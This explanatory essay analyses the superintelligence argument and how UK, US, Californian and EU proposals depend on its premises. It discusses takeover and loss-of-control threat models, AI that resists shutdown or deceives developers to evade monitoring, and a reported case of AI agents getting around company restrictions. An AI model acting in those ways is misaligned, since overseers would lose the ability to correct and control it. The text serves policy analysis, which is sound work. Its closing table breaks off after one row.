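# The superintelligence scenario as a premise for arguments for AI governance

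## The argument, its premises and its terms

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would far outdo people at nearly every kind of thinking. Nobody has built one, but many proposals for regulating AI depend on the prediction that a superintelligence would probably escape human control and that people could not then regain it. The superintelligence argument is the step from this prediction to the conclusion that governments should restrict the development of AI now, before anyone builds a superintelligence. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, is a typical example. It urges Britain to prohibit superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states for a global prohibition, arguing that no state has an interest in a technology "that no one can control".

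The word "now" matters because most safety law follows accidents. If the first accident could do permanent damage, legislators would have to act on a forecast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, calls the general predicament the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may write useless rules if they act before strong evidence arrives, but they may allow serious harm if they wait.

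### Terms

The standard definition of superintelligence, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), is an intellect whose cognitive performance is far above the human level "in virtually all domains of interest". This excludes a chess program that beats every grandmaster, because it does only one thing. It also excludes a system slightly better than the average person at everything, because its performance is not far above the human level.

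Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a more specific standard, "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and proposes to measure it with psychologists' tests for people, scored from 0% to 100%. A system could score 100% and still be no better at planning a coup than a bright graduate, though many fast copies of it might be. The superintelligence argument therefore requires either something well beyond AGI or a reason to think that AGI would soon turn into it.

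Alignment is the propensity of a system to use its abilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. The definition does not specify whether those intentions are the developer's, the user's or society's. Alignment is separate from ability, so a very capable system can be badly aligned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes two ways developers can fail to align a system. In goal misspecification, they train the system on an objective that only roughly matches what they want. For example, a customer-service program rewarded for closing complaints may learn to close them without solving anything. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns a goal that fits its training data but applies it wrongly in new situations.

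A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day, so the models that qualify change every few months. Lawmakers want a more stable definition, so several proposals use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating point operations (FLOP). The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A regulator can count the planned operations before a model exists but can't measure its abilities that early. Compute is a rough proxy for ability, however, because better algorithms achieve the same ability with fewer operations.

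### From Good to the calls for prohibition

The argument goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965), who imagined in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned, so the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. It would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

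Bostrom's 2014 book discussed the superintelligence scenario at length. Brundage's early review of the book, *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, recounts that Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended it and that Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI safe.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. More than 31,000 people have signed it. That May the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement called "mitigating the risk of extinction from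 AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Unlike the letter, it proposes no specific rule, which may be why the heads of the companies were willing to sign it.

Calls to ban superintelligence outright followed. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) covered a public statement from October 2025, and ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) covered a September 2026 bill in the US Congress.

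### The six premises

Advocates state the argument in many versions, and most versions skip a step or two. Spelled out, it looks like this:

1. Possibility premise: developers can build superintelligent AI by methods now in view.
2. Speed premise: it could arrive soon, or improve so quickly once near human level, that institutions could not correct mistakes in time.
3. Misalignment premise: developers will not reliably give such a system the goals they intend.
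4. Power-seeking premise: a misaligned superintelligence would try to gain power over people.
5. Takeover premise: it would succeed, and people could not recover control.
6. Policy premise: the proposed rule would cut the risk by enough to justify its costs, and weaker rules would not.

Therefore governments should adopt the rule, which in this debate means strong restrictions on AI development.

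Premises 1 to 5 describe a course of events. Anyone who thinks all five are fairly likely should believe there is a serious risk of people permanently losing control. But none of the five is about law, so no law follows from them without the policy premise.

Most of the material for the risk half of the argument is in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The philosopher Gregor Betz mapped the book's central argument in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017). On Betz's map, Bostrom argues in chapters 2 to 5 that superintelligence within this century is a serious possibility, because several technological paths lead to it and intelligent systems can help to improve intelligent systems. In chapter 6 he argues that a superintelligence would have the means to bring the earth's resources, including humans, under its control. Chapter 7 adds two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any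 level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal; Brundage gives the example of an agent as intelligent as Einstein who wants only to count blades of grass. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some means, such as resources and survival, are useful for a wide range of final goals, so systems with very different goals are likely to pursue them. Bostrom combines these claims in chapter 8 and concludes that catastrophe is a plausible default outcome.

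Bostrom thought people could not reliably contain a superintelligence, because it would probably see ways of acting on the world that they had missed. If he is right, the only real protection is to give it the right goals, so the argument depends heavily on the misalignment premise. Orthogonality alone does not establish that premise, because it shows only that a highly intelligent system with terrible goals is possible, not how often developers would build one despite trying to avoid it.

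Early critics went mostly for possibility and speed, and Brundage collects three of their objections. The economist Robin Hanson argued that "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks by means of many separate mental modules. There is then no one place to improve it, and no plausible way for one project to pull far ahead of the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace questioned Bostrom's formula for the pace of an intelligence explosion, in which

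rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance,

that is, the effort going into improvement divided by the difficulty of improving further. On this formula growth could surge once the system itself supplies most of the effort. Grace looked for evidence that more effort reliably brings faster progress, took the funding of a technology as the measure of effort, and found surprisingly little. Bengio suggested in 2015 that AI research might hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity. Whales and elephants have bigger brains than people, after all, and are not superintelligent.

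Bengio later signed the extinction statement, and Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names him among the first signatories of the 2025 call for prohibition. His change of view is striking, but it does not refute the old objection, because whether there is a wall depends on how AI progresses and not on what Bengio thinks.

### From a risk to a rule

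The premise that superintelligence could be catastrophic does not by itself imply that its development must be stopped. Good was the first writer to describe the intelligence explosion, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

Bostrom's book contains a more careful argument for starting early. In the reconstruction by Betz it goes as follows. The risks of superintelligence are great, and reducing them will take a period of serious preparation. Society will prepare seriously only once a large research effort is under way. An effort that starts earlier will take longer to succeed, because it starts from more primitive technology. So an early start gives society more time to prepare, and a serious effort should begin. As advice this has dated, since the large research effort is now here. As logic it is still instructive, because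 its first premise is the very risk claim that campaigners for a ban rely on. (Bostrom also set out the opposing case, on the principle that society should slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones.)

The policy premise contains two claims, that the rule would work well enough to justify its drawbacks and that no milder measure would be sufficient. Advocates often don't defend the second claim, but it is especially important to the case for a ban, because a ban gives up whatever good the forbidden systems would have done.

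Milder rules depend on much less of the argument. If someone rejects the takeover premise because they think people would always eventually regain control, the case for banning development loses most of its force, but the case for making companies report serious incidents barely changes. Mandatory reporting requires only that AI systems can do serious harm and that regulators would otherwise hear of it late or never. Rejecting the speed premise arguably strengthens the case for reporting, because slower progress gives institutions time to act on what they learn. Companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have already committed to tracking, documenting and reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office by signing the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

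The pause letter mixes demands of both kinds. In it, the Future of Life Institute asks whether people should risk losing control of their civilization, and also whether they should let machines spread propaganda and automate away all the jobs. Besides the pause, the letter calls for liability for harm, outside audits and watermarks on AI output. A reader who thinks superintelligence is impossible could support these three measures and reject the pause. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) supports continued monitoring of the abilities that could make loss of control possible, but warns that regulators who overestimate the danger may neglect harms that are more immediate and easier to measure.

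### Multiplying the premises

If each of the first five premises has a probability of 0.8, the chance that all five hold, and so that the risk half of the argument holds, is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. At 0.9 each it is about 0.59, and at 0.5 each about 0.03. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that two people who both call every premise "plausible", one meaning 0.8 and the other 0.5, can differ by a factor of ten on the whole. Even a 3% chance of losing control of the future for good would be a very large risk.

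The multiplication is valid only if each number is conditional on the premises before it:

P(all five) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1 to 3) × P(5 given 1 to 4).

The probability assigned to the takeover premise should be the chance that a superintelligence would succeed if it arrived fast, had the wrong goals and tried to gain power. It should not be the overall chance of an AI takeover, which seems much lower because it already reflects doubts about the earlier premises.

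Treating the premises as independent can produce a large error. Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and each of the five premises independently has a 0.9 chance of being true in a dangerous world and a 0.1 chance in a safe one. Someone who does not know which kind of world this is should give each premise, taken alone, a probability of 0.5. Multiplying those five figures gives 0.03, but the true probability that all five premises hold is about 0.30, which is half of 0.9 to the fifth power plus a negligible amount from the safe world. Each premise that turns out true is evidence that the world is dangerous, and so raises the probability of the next. The correct figures to multiply are therefore the probabilities of each premise given that the earlier ones are true, which are 0.5, 0.82, 0.89, 0.90 and 0.90.

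The dependence can also go the other way. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that if systems which relentlessly maximise a goal tend to do great damage, companies have a reason not to build them. In that case, the more dangerous such systems would be, the fewer of them companies are likely to build.

Both defenders and critics of the argument object to treating it as a chain. A defender can complain that the number of links is arbitrary. If someone splits a takeover premise rated at 0.8 into three parts (the system gets hold of resources, it overcomes resistance, people fail to recover) and gives each part a reasonable-sounding 0.8, the premise falls to 0.51 without any new evidence. A defender can also say that a chain leaves out alternative routes. The version in Grace has three steps. If superhuman systems exist, they will probably have goals, those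 goals will probably be bad, and systems with bad goals will probably take the future out of human hands. The last step can happen through rapid destruction or through a gradual accumulation of power and resources. The gradual route hardly needs the speed premise, so multiplying the probabilities of all five premises leaves that route out. The product is the probability of one scenario, and the probability of losing control by any route is at least as high.

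Critics object that the argument's premises may not combine to support its conclusion. Grace's main example is the term "goal-directed". Commercial pressure favours systems that pursue goals in a loose sense, the way a program might try to make a supermarket profitable. The step to power-seeking seems to need a much stronger sense, in which the system seizes every opportunity that would help. If the meaning changes between the two premises, both can be true without the conclusion following. Misalignment raises a similar difficulty because it comes in degrees. Human beings differ in their values too, and a system whose goals are slightly off might be no worse in charge than a stranger. The argument therefore has to show that developers will get a system's goals wrong by enough to matter, and nobody knows how much that is. Grace allows that gaps like these may well have answers.

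Both complaints are fair, but they weaken the final probability more than the list of steps. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith has published a well-known version of the argument that gives a probability for every step. Such an exercise is probably most useful for finding where two people disagree. If one person gets 0.03 and another gets 0.33, they can compare their estimates for each step and may find that they disagree only about, say, speed.

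Different premises also need different kinds of evidence. Bills and public statements show which premises a rule assumes, but not whether those premises are true. Conceptual argument is relevant mainly to possibility and takeover, mathematical models of growth to speed, and philosophical analysis and theorems to misalignment and power-seeking. Measurements of AI progress are relevant to possibility and speed. Safety tests and incidents provide evidence about misalignment and power-seeking in today's systems, and about a superintelligence only by extrapolation. Surveys show what people believe about any of the premises. Evidence for the policy premise has to come from the history of other dangerous technologies and from weighing the risk against the rule's drawbacks.

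## What bills and public statements take from the scenario

A legislator who wants to imprison people for building superintelligence has to define the term and specify which acts count as building it, while a campaigner can leave it vague. These definitions and triggers are good evidence of which premises a proposal depends on, often better evidence than its sponsors' speeches. Some proposals open with human extinction but regulate things that would be worth regulating anyway, while others make sense only if most of the scenario is true.

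### The 2025 Statement and its two conditions

The one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep the result under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in", as quoted in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026).

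The condition about scientific consensus uses the misalignment premise but reverses the burden of proof. Signatories need only believe that nobody has yet shown a superintelligence would have the right goals, not that it would have the wrong ones. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 5% can therefore sign as easily as someone who puts it at 95%. The speed premise hardly matters, because a ban that lasts until scientists agree is coherent even if the technology is fifty years away, though less urgent than if it were due next year.

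The requirement for public buy-in barely depends on the scenario. The prohibition would stay even if researchers solved alignment, as long as voters still did not want machines that outdo them at everything. The requirement is about who should decide whether to build such machines, so a person who regards AI takeover as science fiction could accept it.

It is hard to see how scientists could agree that a superintelligence is safe when nobody may build one. Theory and experiments on weaker systems might provide some of the evidence. But many supporters of a ban also argue that a superintelligence could behave quite differently from weaker systems, and if they are right, no amount of such evidence would establish that it is safe. The prohibition might then be permanent in practice. The Statement also names no one to judge whether either condition holds, which is normal for a petition but would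 be a serious gap in a statute.

A March 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). Its summary quotes both the Statement and the 2023 pause letter in support. But the bill restricts construction, so a senator worried only about electricity prices could vote for it.

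### The House of Lords debate

On 29 January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked the British government what plans it had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. Peers disagreed more about the remedy than about the danger (Parallel Parliament, 2026). They had debated the subject three weeks earlier, after the head of MI5, the domestic security service, warned of autonomous AI that "may evade human oversight and control" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

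Lord Strasburger gave nearly the whole superintelligence argument in about four minutes. He described an AI that improves its own design faster than people can intervene, has goals at odds with theirs, learns that resources and protection from shutdown help it, and seizes power grids and financial systems. He concluded that a moratorium with binding international rules was "our only hope", but admitted that it would be hard to agree on and harder to enforce.

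Hunt's own case relied more on precedent. In the 1980s the Warnock committee on human fertilisation proposed that scientists should not experiment on human embryos beyond 14 days, at a time when they could keep embryos alive for only two. Britain settled the moral question before the technology arrived. The precedent shows that early rules are possible, but it makes the moratorium look a little easier than it would be. Fourteen days is easy to count, and a laboratory that broke the rule would have harmed an embryo, whereas breaking the moratorium could harm the whole country.

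Most of the doubters accepted that the risk was real but questioned whether a moratorium was feasible. Baroness Neville-Jones thought one highly desirable but impossible in the short term while Donald Trump was president, and wanted companies to report what they were doing with AI. Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium unenforceable. He preferred a commission on the ethics of superintelligence and consultation on a law requiring companies to open their models to the government's AI Security Institute, which tests them by voluntary agreement.

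In his objection, Lord Markham accepted more of the scenario than many supporters of a ban do. He argued that superintelligence is probably "a winner-takes-all world", so a one-sided moratorium would let North Korea or al-Qaeda win. He added that superintelligence would take far fewer resources than a nuclear weapon and be much easier to hide.

A state wins the race to superintelligence only if it can control what it builds. If the system is misaligned, the state that builds it first loses along with everyone else, which is why Des Browne argued in the RUSI commentary that an uncontrollable technology would strip every state of its sovereignty. Hunt made the same point about the great powers. Markham and Browne can therefore agree about how powerful superintelligence would be and still want opposite policies. Their disagreement is mostly about alignment. A unilateral ban is hardest to defend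 when control is uncertain. If there were, say, an even chance of controlling the system, a government might think it better to gamble than to let a hostile state gamble first.

Baroness Lloyd defended the government's policy of regulating most AI where people use it, through the existing regulators for each sector. She cited the AI Security Institute's tests of more than 30 models and would not speculate about new laws. Lord Clement-Jones had objected earlier that regulators cannot govern the use of something more intelligent than they are. If the takeover premise is true, he is right, because regulators could no longer step in once such a system was in use. The government's approach does seem adequate for a medical chatbot.

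### The UK bill, clause by clause

On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill to Parliament. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The group had published a draft months before. The passage of Sobel's definition of superintelligence quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* matches the draft, except that "capabilities" has become "capability". The draft also contains the main parts of the bill that the law firm describes: controls on precursors, new criminal offences and a duty to seek a treaty.

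ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as any AI system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities (the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police). The definition does not depend on how intelligent the system is, so a system that surpassed every scientist in every subject but posed no threat to the state would be legal.

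This definition contains half of the takeover premise, that a superintelligence could overpower the state. A system too weak to do so is not a superintelligence under the bill, so the remaining dispute is whether such a system is possible and whether anyone is close to building it. The ban applies whatever the system's goals are. Even a perfectly obedient machine would be illegal if it could defeat the army, which seems sensible, since its owner could use it for a coup. Supporters can therefore defend the core ban without the misalignment and power-seeking premises if they rely on the fear of human misuse instead.

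A prosecutor could hardly prove to a jury that a system can neutralise the army unless the system had been allowed to try. The draft also leaves unclear whether a system must be able to defeat all four authorities or only one. If defeating the police alone is enough, a very good hacking program might qualify. In practice, the draft would therefore rely mostly on what it calls precursors, and each kind of precursor reflects a different premise.

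*Precursor resources* are measurable inputs essential to building superintelligence, and the minister would have to list compute as one of them. Designated suppliers would keep a register of who gets how much of these resources and, as far as they know, for what purpose. Every supplier would have to report suspected offences. These provisions assume that superintelligence is possible and that building it takes a lot of specialised hardware. If Markham is right that superintelligence is cheap to build and easy to hide, the register would miss the projects that matter.

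*Precursor skills* are abilities that indicate a system is getting close. The draft names four:

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into seriously harmful acts
- acquiring money
- developing weapons or other high-risk technology

A skill counts only if the system can exercise it "independently", with no meaningful human direction of the important steps. The list breaks the takeover premise into parts that a laboratory can test. It includes money because resources help with almost any goal, as the instrumental convergence thesis holds. But no clause requires a test of whether a system is inclined to seek resources.

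Developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills, such as filtering training data and not rewarding the behaviour during training. They would also have to manage other abilities that are likely to carry over, such as programming, since a model that is good at finding software bugs is close to being able to exploit them. It is hard to see how a company could keep improving a general-purpose model without coming into conflict with this rule.

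*Precursor accelerants* are research aims that would make superintelligence much more likely or feasible. The list starts with one, automated AI research, and the speed premise is the basis for making it a criminal offence. Research falls under the ban if AI systems materially influence its aims or methods without a person specifying or approving them before each important stage. An engineer who asks a model to write a training script does not commit the offence, but a company that lets a team of AI agents choose its next experiments overnight probably does.

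The maximum penalty for developing superintelligence or pursuing an accelerant is life imprisonment. Companies face fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A court must also order forfeiture of the relevant models, data and hardware, which are then normally destroyed.

The offence is also broader than the definition suggests. Under section 7 of the draft, "facilitating" superintelligence includes any activity designed to materially improve a precursor skill. A company that trained a model to find security holes so that banks could close them might commit the offence without wanting to build a superintelligence, and good intentions are no defence. Where the improvement was a side effect, the court would presume that the work carried a substantial risk. The prosecution would still have to show recklessness, but failure to follow the official precautions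 would usually be enough. In effect, the bill comes close to banning work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable.

The misalignment premise appears, less obviously, in the rule on what a court may count in a developer's favour. Extra precautions help a defendant accused of recklessness, but not if their purpose was to manage the risks of a superintelligence instead of preventing its development. Alignment research, however good, would therefore not help a company against the charge of recklessness, although a judge could consider it in sentencing. The rule makes sense if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, as Sobel told Parliament, and if nobody could reliably tell a developer who had learned how from one who only thought so.

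The clause on response plans fits the scenario less well. It requires the minister to prepare and rehearse plans for the police, the army and the intelligence services to respond if someone develops a superintelligence, which is by definition able to render them ineffective. A supporter can reply that "can cause serious damage" is weaker than "will certainly win", and that the plans also cover systems that are only approaching superintelligence. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the takeover premise a matter of degree and implies that policy can improve the state's ability to fight back.

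The draft bill applies only to activity in the United Kingdom, so developers who built a superintelligence wholly abroad would not break British law. The bill's effect on the overall risk depends mostly on its duty to pursue a worldwide prohibition, which would require ministers to convene international meetings at least twice a year.

The UK government won't back the bill to ban superintelligent AI. It doesn't consider a ban the "right approach", though it is exploring narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). Its refusal does not mean that it rejects the premise that superintelligence is possible, since a minister wrote in December 2025 that the possibility "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Bills from individual members rarely become law without government support.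 Their sponsors often want publicity for an issue (MLex, *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group*, 2026). Sobel argued on PoliticsHome that the bill would make the government face the threat, and wants AI safety on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

### The US bill

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the full bill on 23 September. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that fear of increasingly powerful systems escaping human control motivated both the British and the American bills.

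The American bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on other advanced AI. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. It would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that developers would submit plans before starting work and get approval before releasing anything to the public.

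Individuals who broke the rules could get up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution.

The case for the pause depends on much less of the scenario than the case for the ban, and someone who doubts that anyone will ever build a superintelligence could still find it persuasive. The sponsors' reasons for the pause, given in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, are mainly about the present. They cite a July 2026 incident in which AI agents at OpenAI got around company restrictions, and the danger that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. They also accuse Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic of doing nothing meaningful to honour the promise each had made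 to stop or delay development if a model outran its safeguards.

A pause without a fixed end also has a weakness, because someone has to create and staff the department. An administration that disliked the whole idea, or wanted the pause to last forever, could leave posts empty.

The case for the permanent ban depends on the possibility premise and on some reason to think that superintelligence will stay too dangerous. The 2025 Statement's signatories would allow superintelligence once scientists and the public were satisfied, but the summary of the bill contains no conditions for lifting the ban. A later Congress could repeal it, so "permanent" only means that the ban has no expiry date. Even so, the bill's sponsors are committed to a stronger claim than the signatories are.

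The bill's supporters inside AI companies differ in how much of the argument they accept. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, called existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said only that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong. Some people who share the fear won't support the ban. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach", Roll Call reported.

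The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it, and Fortune judged it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump has rejected what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI and wants to win the race to superintelligence. The bill will lapse unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

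### Would the ban cover models that already exist?

The September announcement came with a one-page summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it has capabilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to have them. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". The performance test, which sets a low threshold, is new, while the disempowerment test is close to the British definition.

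To meet the summary's standard, a system only has to match people, while Bostrom's superintelligence greatly exceeds them. A "broad range" of tasks could also be far fewer than all tasks. The summary doesn't specify which humans set the standard, so a developer can't tell whether to compare a model with the average adult or a Nobel laureate.

On a plain reading, the summary would ban products that people already use. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI released its model Astra on the day of the announcement, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. An AGI matches people at almost all cognitive tasks, which is a broad range, so if Brockman was right, Astra was a superintelligence under the summary. It very probably was one even if he was wrong, because a system can match ordinary people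 at translating, programming, summarising and many other tasks without being AGI.

Sanders evidently meant something narrower. The same day, he described superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human", able to operate beyond human control. A court might read the definition that narrowly. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), a woman had spread irritant chemicals on a rival's doorknob, which the statute's definition of a chemical weapon literally covered. The Supreme Court refused to treat her as a user of chemical weapons, partly because nobody would ordinarily call what she used a chemical weapon. But developers facing 20 years in prison could not safely rely on a court to read the definition narrowly.

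The sponsors seem to have noticed the problem. According to Stan, the bill of 23 September requires a system to beat human performance in "most domains or tasks", rather than just match it. This is better but still vague. The strongest models of late 2026 have a good claim to meet even the new test if they are compared with the average adult, but a weaker claim if they are compared with the best specialist in every field.

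The bill also lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive people and to modify the system's own functions. Roll Call reported that Casar described the bill as banning systems that display these characteristics. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign. The difference matters because a ban could cover present-day models, which can already deceive people.

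Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) attacks the bill on this point. The libertarian magazine argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban, so Congress would be banning today's systems because of what future ones might do. The argument is effective because the sponsors can't easily deny that existing systems have these traits when their whole case for urgency is that those systems have escaped control.

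The sponsors could reply that a system that evades its developer's restrictions and breaks into other companies' computers is dangerous today, so banning it requires no prediction. That is a reasonable defence, but it changes the argument. A rule based on harm that current models do should target that harm, and it does not justify banning models that have surpassed people without causing harm. If the ban instead stops AI at roughly the human level because human-level AI might soon improve itself into something much more powerful, it depends on the speed premise, and the sponsors need to defend that premise openly.

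### Two ways to define superintelligence

The two bills show the basic choice any drafter faces, between a definition by performance and one by power. Performance is easier to test before anything goes wrong, but a definition based on it covers harmless systems. Defining by power covers what people are afraid of, but the definition may be impossible to test until it is too late. Adding precursors makes a definition by power enforceable, but it then covers ordinary systems again.

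Other drafters have combined several criteria. S. 2938, a Senate bill from 2025, would have the government evaluate advanced AI, meaning systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* summarises the bill's definition of superintelligence as AI that is at least as good as people at most kinds of thinking, can work on its own for long stretches, and might rewrite itself to escape human control. CongressDocket's summary of the same bill describes the performance as "superhuman". The summaries therefore differ on whether a system that only equals people is a superintelligence, which suggests that courts may also find the definition hard to apply. In an evaluation programme, a mistake about this would at worst lead to an unnecessary test, but the same wording in a criminal ban could put someone in prison.

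ControlAI and Sobel have also proposed a different definition from the one in their own bill. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes a change to a British cyber security bill that would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. It defines superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The later bill leaves autonomy and escape out of its core definition. The kill switch also fits poorly with the takeover premise, because it is useful only if people notice the danger while they still have the power to press it.

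Lord Tarassenko responded in the Lords by recommending a five-level scale from Google DeepMind. The scale runs from matching an unskilled person to outperforming everyone, and it rates narrow and general systems separately. On this scale, the protein-folding program AlphaFold is already superhuman, but only at one task. A legislature could use the scale to require testing at a lower level and impose prohibitions at the top one, but someone would still have to decide which level each model had reached.

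### Rules that need less of the scenario

California avoided defining superintelligence in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, by regulating a type of harm. The act applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts the heaviest duties on those with revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The act lists ways a model could contribute to such harm, including by "evading the control" of its developer or user.

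California law therefore covers loss of control, but the harm can be far smaller than in the superintelligence scenario. An escaped model that wrecked a hospital network and killed 60 people would meet the threshold, even if it could never defeat an army. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This rule draws on the misalignment premise, but treats misalignment as something to watch for in existing models. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million. That seems proportionate for getting information but far too weak for preventing extinction.

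New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, follows much the same model. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI draws more on the scenario. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models, which the EU's AI Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Companies that sign must assess four specified risks, one of which is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code lists misalignment, self-replication and resistance to shutdown as possible sources of this risk. A signatory must examine them and act if the risk is unacceptable, but it can also conclude that its model is safe and sell it. The American bill from Sanders and Casar uses the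 same threshold to trigger a pause rather than an assessment, so adopting the threshold does not require accepting any particular premise.

Some American proposals follow a similar course. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists catastrophic risk, critical safety incidents and independent verification organisations among the defined terms. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Whether it is too weak depends largely on the speed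 and takeover premises. A judge has time to hear evidence if the danger is apparent months ahead, but the government may not be able to prove imminent risk in time if a model can go from apparently harmless to uncontrollable in a week, or can hide its abilities.

Legislators who take the speed premise seriously can still disagree about policy. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bipartisan House bill, deals with AI that does AI research, the same activity that Sobel's bill would punish with up to life in prison. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, explains that the largest laboratories increasingly use their own systems to run experiments and write code, and that the public does not always see the most advanced ones. Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican,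 propose to monitor how capable these systems are becoming. They take the speed premise seriously enough to want early warning. Sobel and ControlAI disagree with them about the policy premise because they think a warning would not be enough.

The table lists what each measure needs from the first five premises. Each measure also needs its own version of the policy premise.

| Measure | Definition or trigger | Premises required |
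|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Any development of superintelligence, until there is scientific consensus on safety and public buy-in | Possibility; misalignment and takeover as dangers that nobody has ruled out |
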